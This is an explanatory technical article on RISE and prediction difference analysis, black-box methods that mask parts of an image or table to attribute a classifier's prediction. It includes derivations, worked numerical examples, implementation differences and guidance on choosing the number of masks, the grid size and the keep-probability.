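# RISE and prediction difference analysis: explaining a model's output by masking or withholding parts of its input

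## What it means to explain a prediction from inputs and outputs alone

RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) and prediction difference analysis are methods for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model's prediction depends on. The input may be a photograph or a row in a table of patient records. Both methods change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs, and neither requires knowledge of how the model computes its answer. Researchers developed both for classifiers, models that assign an input to one or more classes from a fixed list, such as "sheep" and "cow".

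Each method produces a set of attributions. An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of an input mattered to one prediction of one model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they define as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Attribution is much narrower, so a person can have a perfectly accurate attribution for one prediction and still have little idea what the model will do with the next input.

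When the input is an image and the parts are its pixels, the attributions form an image called an importance map or saliency map, usually shown as a coloured overlay with red for the highest values. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the paper that introduced the method, begins with a photograph of several sheep, one of them black. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, gave "sheep" a probability of 26% and "cow" 17%, although the photograph contains no cow. The paper's importance map for "sheep" is red over the white sheep, and its map for "cow" is red over the black one. An attribution is therefore specific to a class as well as to an image and a model, and the same pixels can matter a great deal for "cow" and hardly at all for "sheep".

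An attribution explains a single number, called the score. In most work on images, the score is the probability that the model gives to one class. The same quantity can also be written as odds, which are the probability that the class is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 1.39. In a classifier with a single yes-or-no output, this logarithm is the logit, the raw score that the network computes before a final step turns it into a probability. A classifier with many classes computes one logit for each. Its final step, the softmax, exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

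The choice of which output to explain affects the maps. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 looks negligible, but the odds go from 99 to 999 and their logarithm from 4.6 to 6.9. A feature responsible for that rise would seem unimportant on the probability scale but very important on the logarithmic one. With a softmax, the probability of "sheep" can also fall either because the logit for "sheep" fell or because the logit for "cow" rose, and the probability alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit, while Petsiuk and colleagues explain the probability, so their maps of the same prediction could differ even if their methods were otherwise identical.

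One run of the model on one input is a query. A person who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has black-box access. White-box access also lets them read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) or its gradients (how fast the score changes as each of those values changes). Many popular attribution methods for images need white-box access, and some work only with certain network designs. RISE needs only black-box access, and so does prediction difference analysis in its basic form, but both require more queries.

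Black-box methods are useful even to people who can look inside the model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares methods built for particular network designs and uses RISE as a control. The comparison with RISE shows whether tailoring a method to a network and using its internals makes the explanations more faithful to the model.

### Taking a part away

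Both methods test whether a part of the input matters by removing it and observing how the model's output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify 26 methods that work this way. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributes any difference in outcome to that circumstance. On their account, three choices fully specify a method in this family: how it removes a part, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarizes the results as a number for each part.

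Zeiler and Fergus (2013) give a simple example with images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this for every position of the square. Plotting those probabilities as a picture gives an importance map in which low values mark the parts that matter.

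One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and, with the ball still in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". Another photograph shows a car with writing on it. The most strongly activated group of units in the network's fifth layer responded to the writing, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Looking only at the strongest internal response would have identified the wrong part of the car, which is a fair argument for measuring the output directly.

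### What stands in the gap

Zeiler and Fergus replaced part of the image with a grey square rather than removing it. Some substitution of this kind is nearly always necessary, because most models accept only complete inputs. A network built for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels expects 150,528 numbers and cannot run on fewer.

Alternatives to substitution rarely help. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who devised prediction difference analysis in 2008, considered three ways of making a feature unknown, which *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) reviews. The first is to label the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the classifier without the feature, but this is impractical for a deep network whose inputs have thousands of pixels, and it produces a different model from the one that made the prediction. The third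 is to simulate the feature's absence by putting other values in its place and averaging the results.

These stand-ins are the replacement values. Most of the ones in use fall under the following kinds, which follow the inventory that Covert and colleagues drew up:

- Zeros. The hole looks black, or takes on an average colour if the software has already subtracted the mean of the training images. RISE uses zeros.
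- A fixed default, such as mid-grey for a pixel or the average value for a column in a table.
- Neighbouring pixels, stretched to cover the hole.
- A blurred version of the same region. Blurring wipes out fine detail but leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable, so Covert and colleagues do not count it as full removal.
- Values from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the rest of the input. In practice these often come from other examples in the dataset. This is marginal sampling.
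- Values that fit the rest of the input. They may come from a small statistical model of how neighbouring pixels go together, or from a generative model that paints in the missing region. This is conditional sampling.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes Zhou and colleagues' variant of the Zeiler and Fergus procedure, which covers each region with random pixel values instead of grey.

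None of these ways of removing part of an image is neutral. A hole with a sharp outline adds a shape that the classifier may respond to. Petsiuk and colleagues give an example from the reverse operation, in which pixels are added to a blank canvas. If the added region is oval, the classifier may report a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp outline, but a good classifier can often infer the lost detail in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the score barely changes even when the patch mattered.

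Sampling replacement values from real data can also cause problems. Suppose the temperature is withheld from a weather record for a day in January. Marginal sampling may replace it with a temperature from July. This creates an out-of-distribution input, a combination absent from the model's training data, and the model's output on it may mean little. Conditional sampling would supply a more realistic winter temperature. But because that value is chosen to fit the month, it may be close to the original, and the temperature may then look unimportant even if the model uses it heavily.

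Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional approaches coincide only when the features are independent of one another, and the pixels of a photograph are not. Covert and colleagues favor conditional sampling, arguing that only it is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They concede that it is hard to compute, and they cite other researchers who see advantages in the marginal version. The disagreement is partly about what one wants to know. Varying the input numbers independently suits someone who wants to know how the model's formula responds to each one, while keeping the combinations realistic suits someone who wants to know what information a feature adds to the rest of the input. Readers can't tell which of these an attribution measures unless it is reported with its replacement values.

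### The two methods, and a relative

Prediction difference analysis withholds one feature at a time. It replaces the feature with a series of values, averages the model's probability for the class over them, and compares that average with the probability for the full input, usually as a difference in log odds called the weight of evidence. A feature counts as evidence for the class if the model is less confident without it, and as evidence against the class if the model is more confident. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's original version draws the replacement values by marginal sampling. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues adapted the method to deep networks for images, withholding small square patches instead of single pixels and drawing replacements that fit the surrounding pixels. They tested it on photographs and on brain scans of HIV patients.

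RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2018, removes many randomly chosen regions of an image at once. It makes thousands of copies of the image, each with a different random combination of regions dimmed towards zero, and queries the model on every copy. Each copy has a mask, an array that records how much of each pixel remains, from 0 for removed to 1 for kept. The importance map is the average of all the masks, each weighted by the score that its copy received. A pixel therefore gets a high value if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible. Prediction difference analysis instead measures the effect of removing a patch from an otherwise intact image. In the RISE paper's experiments, a typical copy was missing about half of the image, so a pixel's value reflects how the model does with that pixel and a random half of the others.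 *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on two families of image networks, includes RISE among its black-box methods.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which greys out random selections of superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) and runs the model on each altered copy. LIME then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attributions.

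### The model and the world

An attribution describes a model, and the model may be wrong. In the photograph of sheep, the importance map for "cow" is red over the black sheep. The map correctly locates the pixels that raised the probability of "cow", and it exposes a mistake in ResNet50's classification.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built such a case by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted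 the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small and the classifier was designed to be flawed, but the explanations were useful because they showed that it relied on snow, which has nothing to do with what makes an animal a wolf.

A map is therefore not wrong just because it differs from a person's view of what matters in the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road to predict "car", a map that highlights the road is right, but it would score poorly on a test that measures how well maps stay inside a hand-drawn box around the car.

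The same caution applies to causal claims. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the target class. An attribution that ranks the ID number highest could correctly describe a model trained on that data, even though changing a patient's number would not affect their health. Sarpong and Commey warn that reading attributions as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state them.

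An importance map also does not explain how the model came to be the way it is. Petsiuk and colleagues reasonably suggest that ResNet50 may have seen too few black sheep in training. The map cannot confirm or rule this out; someone would have to go through the training images and count them.

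## How RISE computes an importance map

In RISE, a pixel's importance is the average score of the masked copies in which that pixel is visible. Covert and colleagues call this kind of summary "mean when included".

Petsiuk and colleagues state the definition for masks whose values are all 0 or 1. Let I be the image and M a random mask. Multiplying each pixel of I by the value of M at that pixel gives the masked copy, written I ⊙ M, and f(I ⊙ M) is the copy's score. The importance of a pixel λ is then

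S(λ) = E( f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 )

E is the expected value, the average over all possible masks weighted by each mask's probability. The condition after the bar restricts the average to masks that keep λ.

### From the definition to a weighted sum of masks

Taken literally, the definition calls for a separate average for each of the 50,176 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. A short derivation turns it into a single sum that covers all of them. The first step writes the expected value out in full, as each possible score times its probability:

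S(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ m) · P( M = m | M(λ) = 1 )

The sum runs over every possible mask m. The probability of m, given that the mask keeps λ, equals the probability that both things happen divided by the probability that the mask keeps λ. The divisor is the same for every m, so it can go in front of the sum:

S(λ) = 1 / P( M(λ) = 1 ) · Σ f(I ⊙ m) · P( M = m and M(λ) = 1 )

If m hides λ, the two events in the last bracket cannot both happen, and their joint probability is 0. If m keeps λ, the second event follows from the first, and the joint probability is just P( M = m ). Since m(λ) is 0 in the one case and 1 in the other, the expression m(λ) · P( M = m ) covers both:

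S(λ) = 1 / P( M(λ) = 1 ) · Σ f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P( M = m )

The mask value M(λ) is always 0 or 1, so its mean E( M(λ) ) equals the probability that it is 1. This probability is the divisor, and it equals the keep-probability p.

The pixel λ now appears inside the sum only as m(λ), and a mask's score does not depend on λ. One query per mask is therefore enough for all pixels. Up to a constant factor, the importance map is the sum of all the masks, each multiplied by its score.

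### Three cells by hand

Suppose an image has only three cells, and a random mask keeps each one with probability 0.5. The model's score is 0.9 if cells 1 and 2 are both visible, 0.4 if cell 1 is visible and cell 2 is not, and 0.1 otherwise. Cell 3 has no effect on the score. There are eight possible masks, all equally likely:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
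| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The four masks that keep cell 1 have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, so the cell's importance is 2.6/4 = 0.65. The masks that keep cell 2 have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.50. Cell 2 is less important because it helps only when cell 1 is also visible. The masks that keep cell 3 have scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.375, even though the model does not use that cell.

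### Estimating the sum from a sample

Nobody can list all the masks for a real image. Even a coarse grid of 49 cells allows 2⁴⁹ of them, about 563 trillion. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore estimate the sum by the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing a random sample and averaging over it. With N masks M₁ to M_N, the estimate is

S(λ) ≈ 1 / ( N · E( M(λ) ) ) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

The probabilities P( M = m ) have dropped out of the formula because likelier masks turn up more often in the sample.

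Six random masks for the three-cell image might look like this:

| Draw | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The scores of the masks that keep cell 1 add up to 1.7. The totals for cells 2 and 3 are 1.1 and 1.5. Dividing each total by N · p = 6 × 0.5 = 3 gives the second row below.

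| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact importance | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Estimate, dividing by N · p | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0.500 |
| Estimate, dividing by the number of masks that keep the cell | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0.375 |

The estimate puts the useless cell 3 well above cell 2, mostly because cell 3 happened to be visible in four of the six copies, while the formula divides by the expected three. Dividing by the actual count, as in the last row, corrects for this. Cell 2's score is still slightly too low to overtake cell 3's, because only one of the three masks that kept cell 2 also kept cell 1, when on average half would.

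Both kinds of error shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so halving them takes about four times as many masks. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather-forecasting models, measured the effect by comparing maps made from independent sets of masks. In a test of only nine cases, the average correlation between maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. Petsiuk and colleagues show some of RISE's failures, in which the map picks out the important features but has noise scattered over the background, and they attribute this partly to sampling.

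*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue images, counts RISE's unbiased estimate as a strength. The estimate is unbiased in the statistical sense, meaning that overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many repeated runs, but a single run can still be as far off as the one above.

### How RISE makes its masks

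The simplest random mask would keep or remove each pixel independently. Petsiuk and colleagues argue against this because slight changes scattered over individual pixels can swing a classifier's score for reasons largely unrelated to the picture's content. They also argue that a larger set of masks needs a larger sample, and this method would have 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks.

The second reason needs some qualification, because the error of a Monte Carlo average depends on the sample size and how much the scores vary, not on how many masks exist. The problem with masking single pixels is that one pixel in 50,176 hardly changes the score, so its effect is hard to detect among the variation caused by all the others. Masking a block of a thousand pixels is much more likely to change the score noticeably.

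RISE therefore starts from a coarse grid. With the paper's settings, each mask takes three steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, setting each cell to 1 with probability 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells, so that values change gradually from one cell to the next.
3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

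The coarse grid cuts the number of patterns to 2⁴⁹ and makes each random choice affect a sizeable region. Interpolation avoids misleading hard edges and makes the finished map smooth. The random offset shifts the cell boundaries in every copy. Without it, pixels at the centre of a cell would always be treated differently from pixels at its edge, and the fixed grid could show up as a pattern in the map. The paper gives the cell size as 224/7 = 32 pixels, and the width of 8 × 32 = 256 pixels allows for one spare cell. Because only seven cells are stretched over the 256 pixels, each is nearly 37 pixels wide.

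The size of the cells also limits the detail a map can show. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that grids with fewer than about six cells to a side converge quickly to accurate but coarse maps, while very fine grids give noisy maps unless the sample is large. He also pointed out that a grid can come out all ones or all zeros, which shows the model the whole image or none of it and so cannot help distinguish one pixel from another. This practically never happens with 49 cells and p = 0.5, but it does at more extreme settings. DIANNA's *Model Interpretation for Pretrained ImageNet Model using RISE*, a tutorial for an open-source explanation library, uses 1,000 masks on a 6 by 6 grid with p = 0.1. The chance of an empty grid is then 0.9³⁶, or about 2.3%, so about 23 of the 1,000 queries would use blank images.

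### What the interpolated masks change

After interpolation, a mask can have values between 0 and 1. Where the mask's value is 0.3, the copy shows the pixel at 30% of its original intensity. The derivation above assumed that masks contain only zeros and ones, so the definition of importance as a conditional average now holds only approximately.

The mean mask value at each pixel is still p, because interpolation only takes weighted averages of cells whose mean is p. The chance that a pixel is fully visible is much smaller, because for most pixels a value of exactly 1 requires all four of the nearest cells to be 1. At p = 0.5, this happens in one mask out of sixteen, so averaging over only those masks would discard nearly all the queries. The formula instead weights every copy in proportion to how visible the pixel was in it, so a copy that shows the pixel at half intensity gets half the weight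 of one that shows it in full.

Interpolation also ties neighbouring pixels together, since they get their values from the same cells. If the masks for the three-cell image always kept or hid cells 2 and 3 together, only four masks would remain, and the two that keep cell 3 would score 0.9 and 0.1. Cell 3 would have an importance of 0.50, the same as cell 2, even though it doesn't affect the model's output. In a real map, a useless pixel can likewise pick up some of the importance of a nearby pixel, and with cells about 37 pixels wide this can happen at distances of up to roughly 70 pixels. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, defend the smoothing because a pixel near an important pixel is often important as well. That is more reasonable for pixels within a sheep's body than for the sky just above its back.

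### The whole procedure

```
inputs:  image I, 224 by 224 pixels
         f, a function that returns the score of the chosen class
         N = 4000, p = 0.5

total = array of zeros, 224 by 224
repeat N times:
    grid  = 7 by 7 array, each cell 1 with probability p, otherwise 0
    large = grid enlarged to 256 by 256 by bilinear interpolation
    x, y  = two random whole numbers from 0 to 31
    mask  = the 224 by 224 piece of large that starts at column x, row y
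    score = f(I times mask, pixel by pixel)
    total = total + score times mask
return total / (N times p)
```

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the image classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The masks do not depend on the class being explained, so if each query returns all the class probabilities, the same queries can produce a map for every class.

Published implementations follow this outline but differ in ways that affect the importance values. Some mask the image after preprocessing. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that this fills the masked areas with whatever colour zero represents at that stage. DIANNA's tutorial masks after preprocessing, so its masked areas are the average colour rather than black.

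Implementations also differ in the final division. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* passes both the number of masks, N, and p to its normalising step, as the definition requires. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* divides by N alone, as does the formula in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. At p = 0.5, their values are half as large as the RISE paper's. The order of the pixels is the same, but raw values from two implementations are directly comparable only if both use the same divisor.

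Facebook's code also departs from the paper by passing each class's output through a sigmoid, which turns one logit into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other classes. For a classifier trained with a softmax, this score differs from the probability that the paper explains. The code's documentation also describes p as the probability of setting a cell to 0, but the code sets a cell to 1 with probability p. This makes no difference at the default of 0.5, but a user who follows the documentation and sets p = 0.2 will get masks that hide 80% of the image instead of the expected 20%.

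### Why an irrelevant pixel does not get zero

In the three-cell example, cell 3 has no effect on the score but still has an importance of 0.375, which is the mean score over all eight masks (3.0/8). The masks that keep cell 3 have the same average score as the full set because keeping or removing cell 3 doesn't change the score.

This gives RISE maps a background level that has nothing to do with any pixel in particular. To see how importance relates to it, let K be the mean score of the copies that keep a cell and R the mean score of the copies that hide it. K is the importance that RISE assigns. A fraction p of the copies keep the cell and the rest hide it, so the overall mean is pK + (1 − p)R. Subtracting this from K gives

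K − ( pK + (1 − p)R ) = (1 − p)K − (1 − p)R = (1 − p)(K − R)

Importance minus the mean score is therefore (1 − p) times the difference between the mean score with the cell visible and the mean score with it hidden. The three cells bear this out:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score with the cell visible (K) | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Mean score with the cell hidden (R) | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
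| K − R | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Importance minus mean score | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0 |

The algebra needs only binary masks. K − R measures the cell's own effect because the cells are masked independently, so the copies that keep the cell and the copies that hide it are alike, on average, in everything else. A similar result holds for interpolated masks, where importance minus the mean score equals the covariance between the score and the pixel's mask value, divided by p. The covariance is positive if the score tends to be higher when the pixel is more visible, though some of that may be due to neighbouring pixels.

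Hatakeyama and colleagues propose mapping K − R itself and call the result debiased RISE. They prove that a pixel whose removal never changes the score then gets exactly zero. The "bias" they remove is the background level, so this does not contradict the review that calls RISE unbiased. Their version needs no extra queries. It replaces the weight m(λ)/p in the sum with (m(λ) − p) / (p(1 − p)). This is equivalent to taking an ordinary RISE map, subtracting the mean score of the sampled copies and dividing the result by 1 − p. Anyone who has kept the scores can convert an old map this way, although a map from code that divides by N alone must first be divided by p.

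The conversion subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it cannot change the order of the pixels or reduce the sampling noise. With the six sampled masks, whose mean score is 0.333, it gives 0.47, 0.07 and 0.33 for the three cells, and cell 3 still wrongly ranks above cell 2. The conversion does give the map a meaningful zero. XAITK's *RISEScoring*, part of another open-source toolkit, applies the correction only if users supply the value of p they used to make the masks.

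### Reading the colours

The background level can differ greatly from one map to the next. Hatakeyama and colleagues used RISE to explain a classifier's correct predictions for photographs of traffic signs. The values in one map ran from 0.016 to 0.023, and those in another from 0.375 to 0.550. The lowest value in the second map was about sixteen times the highest value in the first, so no fixed threshold could separate important pixels from unimportant ones in both.

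Plotting software usually hides this by stretching each map's own range over the full colour scale, so red means only "highest in this map". In DIANNA's tutorial, for example, ResNet50 gave "bee" a probability of 0.92 for an image of a bee. The tutorial also plots maps for the next four classes, down to "garden spider" at 0.005. If each map has its own colour scale, the one for "garden spider" will have a red region as vivid as the one for "bee", although its scores may vary by only a fraction of a percentage point. A colour bar with numbers, or one scale shared by all the maps, would show the difference.

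Blue is harder to interpret than red, because it may mark pixels that don't matter or pixels that count against the class. Suppose that showing cell 3 in the three-cell image halves the score, whatever else is visible. The importance of cell 3 then falls to 0.19, below the new mean score of 0.28. A plain RISE value can't be negative, because probabilities can't be, so evidence against a class appears only as a value below the mean. If a map contains such evidence, that region will be the deepest blue and the irrelevant background will be some shade in between. Otherwise, the background will be the deepest blue. The two cases can be distinguished only if the color scale marks the mean score, for example with white at the mean, red above it and blue below. Even then, small dips below the mean can be sampling noise.

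After removing the background level, Hatakeyama and colleagues found both positive and negative regions in ordinary photographs. In a picture that the classifier labelled "drum", the values were positive around the drum and negative around a heart-shaped weight. In one labelled "suit", the suit was positive and the necktie negative. The classifier also has a class for neckties, so the tie may have lowered the probability of "suit" just by raising the necktie logit. Running RISE on the logit for "suit" would help to test this.

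## Choosing RISE's settings and telling signal from noise

RISE has four settings: how many masks to draw, how finely to divide the grid, what share of the cells to keep, and what to put in the masked areas. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 or 8,000 masks, a 7 by 7 grid, a keep-probability of 0.5, and zeros. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* points out that their paper does not explain these choices. The values do not suit every image. Poor settings usually still produce a plausible map, with smooth red and blue regions that reflect chance or the masks more than the model.

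### The number of masks

Using more masks reduces sampling error but requires more queries. With too few masks, patches of noise cover the map. Because RISE interpolates its masks, these patches are smooth and about as wide as a grid cell, so they are easy to mistake for real features.

Part of the noise is avoidable. It arises, as in the six-mask example, because RISE divides every pixel's total by the expected number of masks that keep it, N · p, and not by the actual number. Suppose a model returns 0.9 for every input. No pixel matters, so the map should be flat. With binary masks, the estimate for a pixel is

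0.9 · n / (N · p)

where n is the number of masks that keep it. For 4,000 masks and p = 0.5, n has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of √(4000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 31.6. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore 0.9 × 31.6/2000, or about 0.014. On a fixed 7 by 7 grid, the lowest and highest of the 49 values would typically be near 0.87 and 0.93. Stretched over the full colour scale, they would make a vivid pattern for a model that ignores its input. These figures are arithmetic, not measurements. Interpolating the masks lowers the standard deviation by about a third but leaves a pattern.

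Either of two small changes to the formula removes this error without further queries:

- Divide each pixel's weighted total by the sum of that pixel's own mask values. For the constant model, this gives exactly 0.9 everywhere.
- Subtract the mean score from every copy's score before weighting the masks. For the constant model, every weight is then zero, and so is the map.

The subtraction has to come before the weighting. Done on a finished map, as in debiased RISE, it leaves the pattern in place.

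*GeoXplain* goes a little further. Its formula subtracts the mean from both the scores and the mask values, then divides by the variation in the pixel's own mask values, which gives the slope of a regression line of score on visibility. With binary masks, this slope is the mean score of the sampled copies that show the cell minus the mean score of those that hide it. For the six sampled masks of the three-cell image, the slopes are 0.47, 0.07 and 0.13, compared with 0.47, 0.07 and 0.33 in the debiased map and true differences of 0.55, 0.25 and 0. The useless third cell is much closer to zero but still ranks above the second, because no formula can make up for the combinations of cells that the sample missed.

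### When to stop

*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* tested whether RISE produces similar maps from different sets of random masks, using 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet-50. For each photograph, the researchers made three maps from three independent sets of 32,768 masks, about four times as many masks as the RISE paper used for that network. They measured the distance between two maps as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels, and counted a photograph as converged if the distances were below 2,000. Only 389 of the 1,000 photographs converged. One of these, a photograph of a bull mastiff, still had some pairs of maps too far apart at 8,000 masks.

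The figure of 389 depends heavily on the threshold. The researchers set it at the peak of the histogram of distances and confirmed by eye that it gave good results, so a large share of the photographs was bound to fall on the wrong side of it. They also used one divisor for all pixels, so some of the disagreement may be the avoidable error described above. The result is still a good reason not to assume 8,000 masks are enough.

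Sakowicz found much higher agreement between runs. He ran RISE three times on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 8,000 masks for ResNet50, and compared the maps using the structural similarity index. The average was 0.9996, where 1 means identical. But this index can be high for maps that convey very little. In his experiments it rose as the masks hid less of the image, while other measures of quality fell. If the masks hid nothing, all maps would be identical and useless. His ResNet50 maps also had a mean deletion score (a measure of faithfulness, where lower is better) of 0.0988 with a standard deviation of 0.0145, which is a lot of variation for maps that score as nearly identical.

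*GeoXplain* has the most useful design. It compared maps of the weather model Aurora from two independent series of masks on an 18 by 36 grid. The maps' average correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. Over the same range, a separate measure of each series' self-consistency rose from 0.30 to 1.00. Self-consistency is weak evidence because a running average always settles, as the thousandth mask can shift it by only about a thousandth. A map that has stopped changing may still be far from the one another set of masks would give.

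A user can run the same test on any image:

1. Draw two sets of N masks with different random seeds and make a map from each.
2. Compute the correlation r between the two maps, pixel by pixel.
3. If r is too low, add masks to both sets and repeat.
4. Average the two maps and use the result.

All the test's queries also contribute to the final map. At each pixel, half the difference between the two maps is a rough estimate of the error in their average.

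The first value of r can predict how many more masks the user will need. If the noise in the two maps is independent and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, then

r = N / (N + c)

where c is a constant for that image, model and choice of settings. A correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives c ≈ 482, and the formula then predicts 0.06 at 32 masks, just as *GeoXplain* measured. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks in each set, and 0.95 about 9,200. The averaged map is better than r suggests. Its expected correlation with the map that infinitely many masks would give is √(2r/(1 + r)), or about 0.90 when r is 0.68.

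A low correlation may be due to chance. A map from a 7 by 7 grid contains only about 49 independent values, so two maps of pure noise will often correlate at 0.14 or more in either direction. A high correlation rules out only sampling noise. Both maps use the same grid, keep-probability and replacement value, so they will share any distortion these cause.

### The size of the grid

Fine grids need far more masks than coarse ones. Sakowicz found that about 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid, but with more than 12 cells to a side, his maps were noisy unless he used over 10,000. A rough calculation shows why the number rises so fast. Halving a cell's width cuts its area to a quarter. If its effect on the score shrinks in proportion, the error must also shrink to a quarter to keep the map equally clear, which takes 16 times as many masks.

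Sakowicz also compared four grids on 200 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50 and 4,000 masks per map. The table shows how often the highest point of the map fell inside a hand-drawn box around an object of the right class:

| Grid | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 77% | 71% |
| 5 by 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 7 by 7 | 89% | 85% |
| 9 by 9 | 90% | 86% |

Going from a 4 by 4 grid to 7 by 7 helped a good deal, and going to 9 by 9 helped very little more. A box around the object is an imperfect standard, but it shows when a grid is too coarse to locate anything precisely.

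When cells are too large, the map merges neighbouring objects into one blob. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, maps of photographs with several dogs had more distinct peaks, focused on individual dogs, as the grid went from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7. Finer grids affected stability less predictably, making independent maps differ more for the Yorkshire terriers but less for the pugs. The researchers found no sign that object size determines the best cell size.

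When cells are small compared with the object, their edges cut it into pieces that the classifier may not recognise separately. Sakowicz calls this feature slicing. He demonstrated it on a photograph of goldfish, starting with a hand-made mesh that gave every fish its own cell. When he added an edge through the most important fish, its importance dropped and another fish became the peak of the map. Cutting that fish moved the peak again, even though the photograph and classifier stayed the same. RISE's random offsets reduce this effect by moving the edges from one mask to the next, but they cannot help when an object is always wider than a cell.

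A fine grid splits an object across more cells, so it also needs a higher keep-probability, p. An object spread over four cells is wholly visible in about 6% of masks at p = 0.5, but in only 0.02% at p = 0.125.

### The keep-probability

At a high p, nearly every copy shows enough of the object for the classifier to recognise it, so the scores barely vary. At a low p, most copies show too little to recognise, and the whole map depends on the few informative ones. Sakowicz recommends values between 0.2 and 0.5.

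The case for setting p below 0.5 is clearest for photographs with several objects of the same class. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* reports that, for a photograph of several goldfish, independent maps still disagreed after 32,768 masks at p = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They converged at p = 0.1, but only near the end of the run. The suggested explanation is that hiding half the picture nearly always leaves at least one goldfish in view.

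Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a photograph contains six goldfish, each in its own cell, and the score is 0.9 if any fish is visible and 0 otherwise. With 4,000 binary masks, the figures are:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copies with no fish visible | 1.6% | 53% |
| Importance of a fish minus the mean score | 0.014 | 0.478 |
| Sampling error of a background cell, plain formula | 0.014 | 0.030 |
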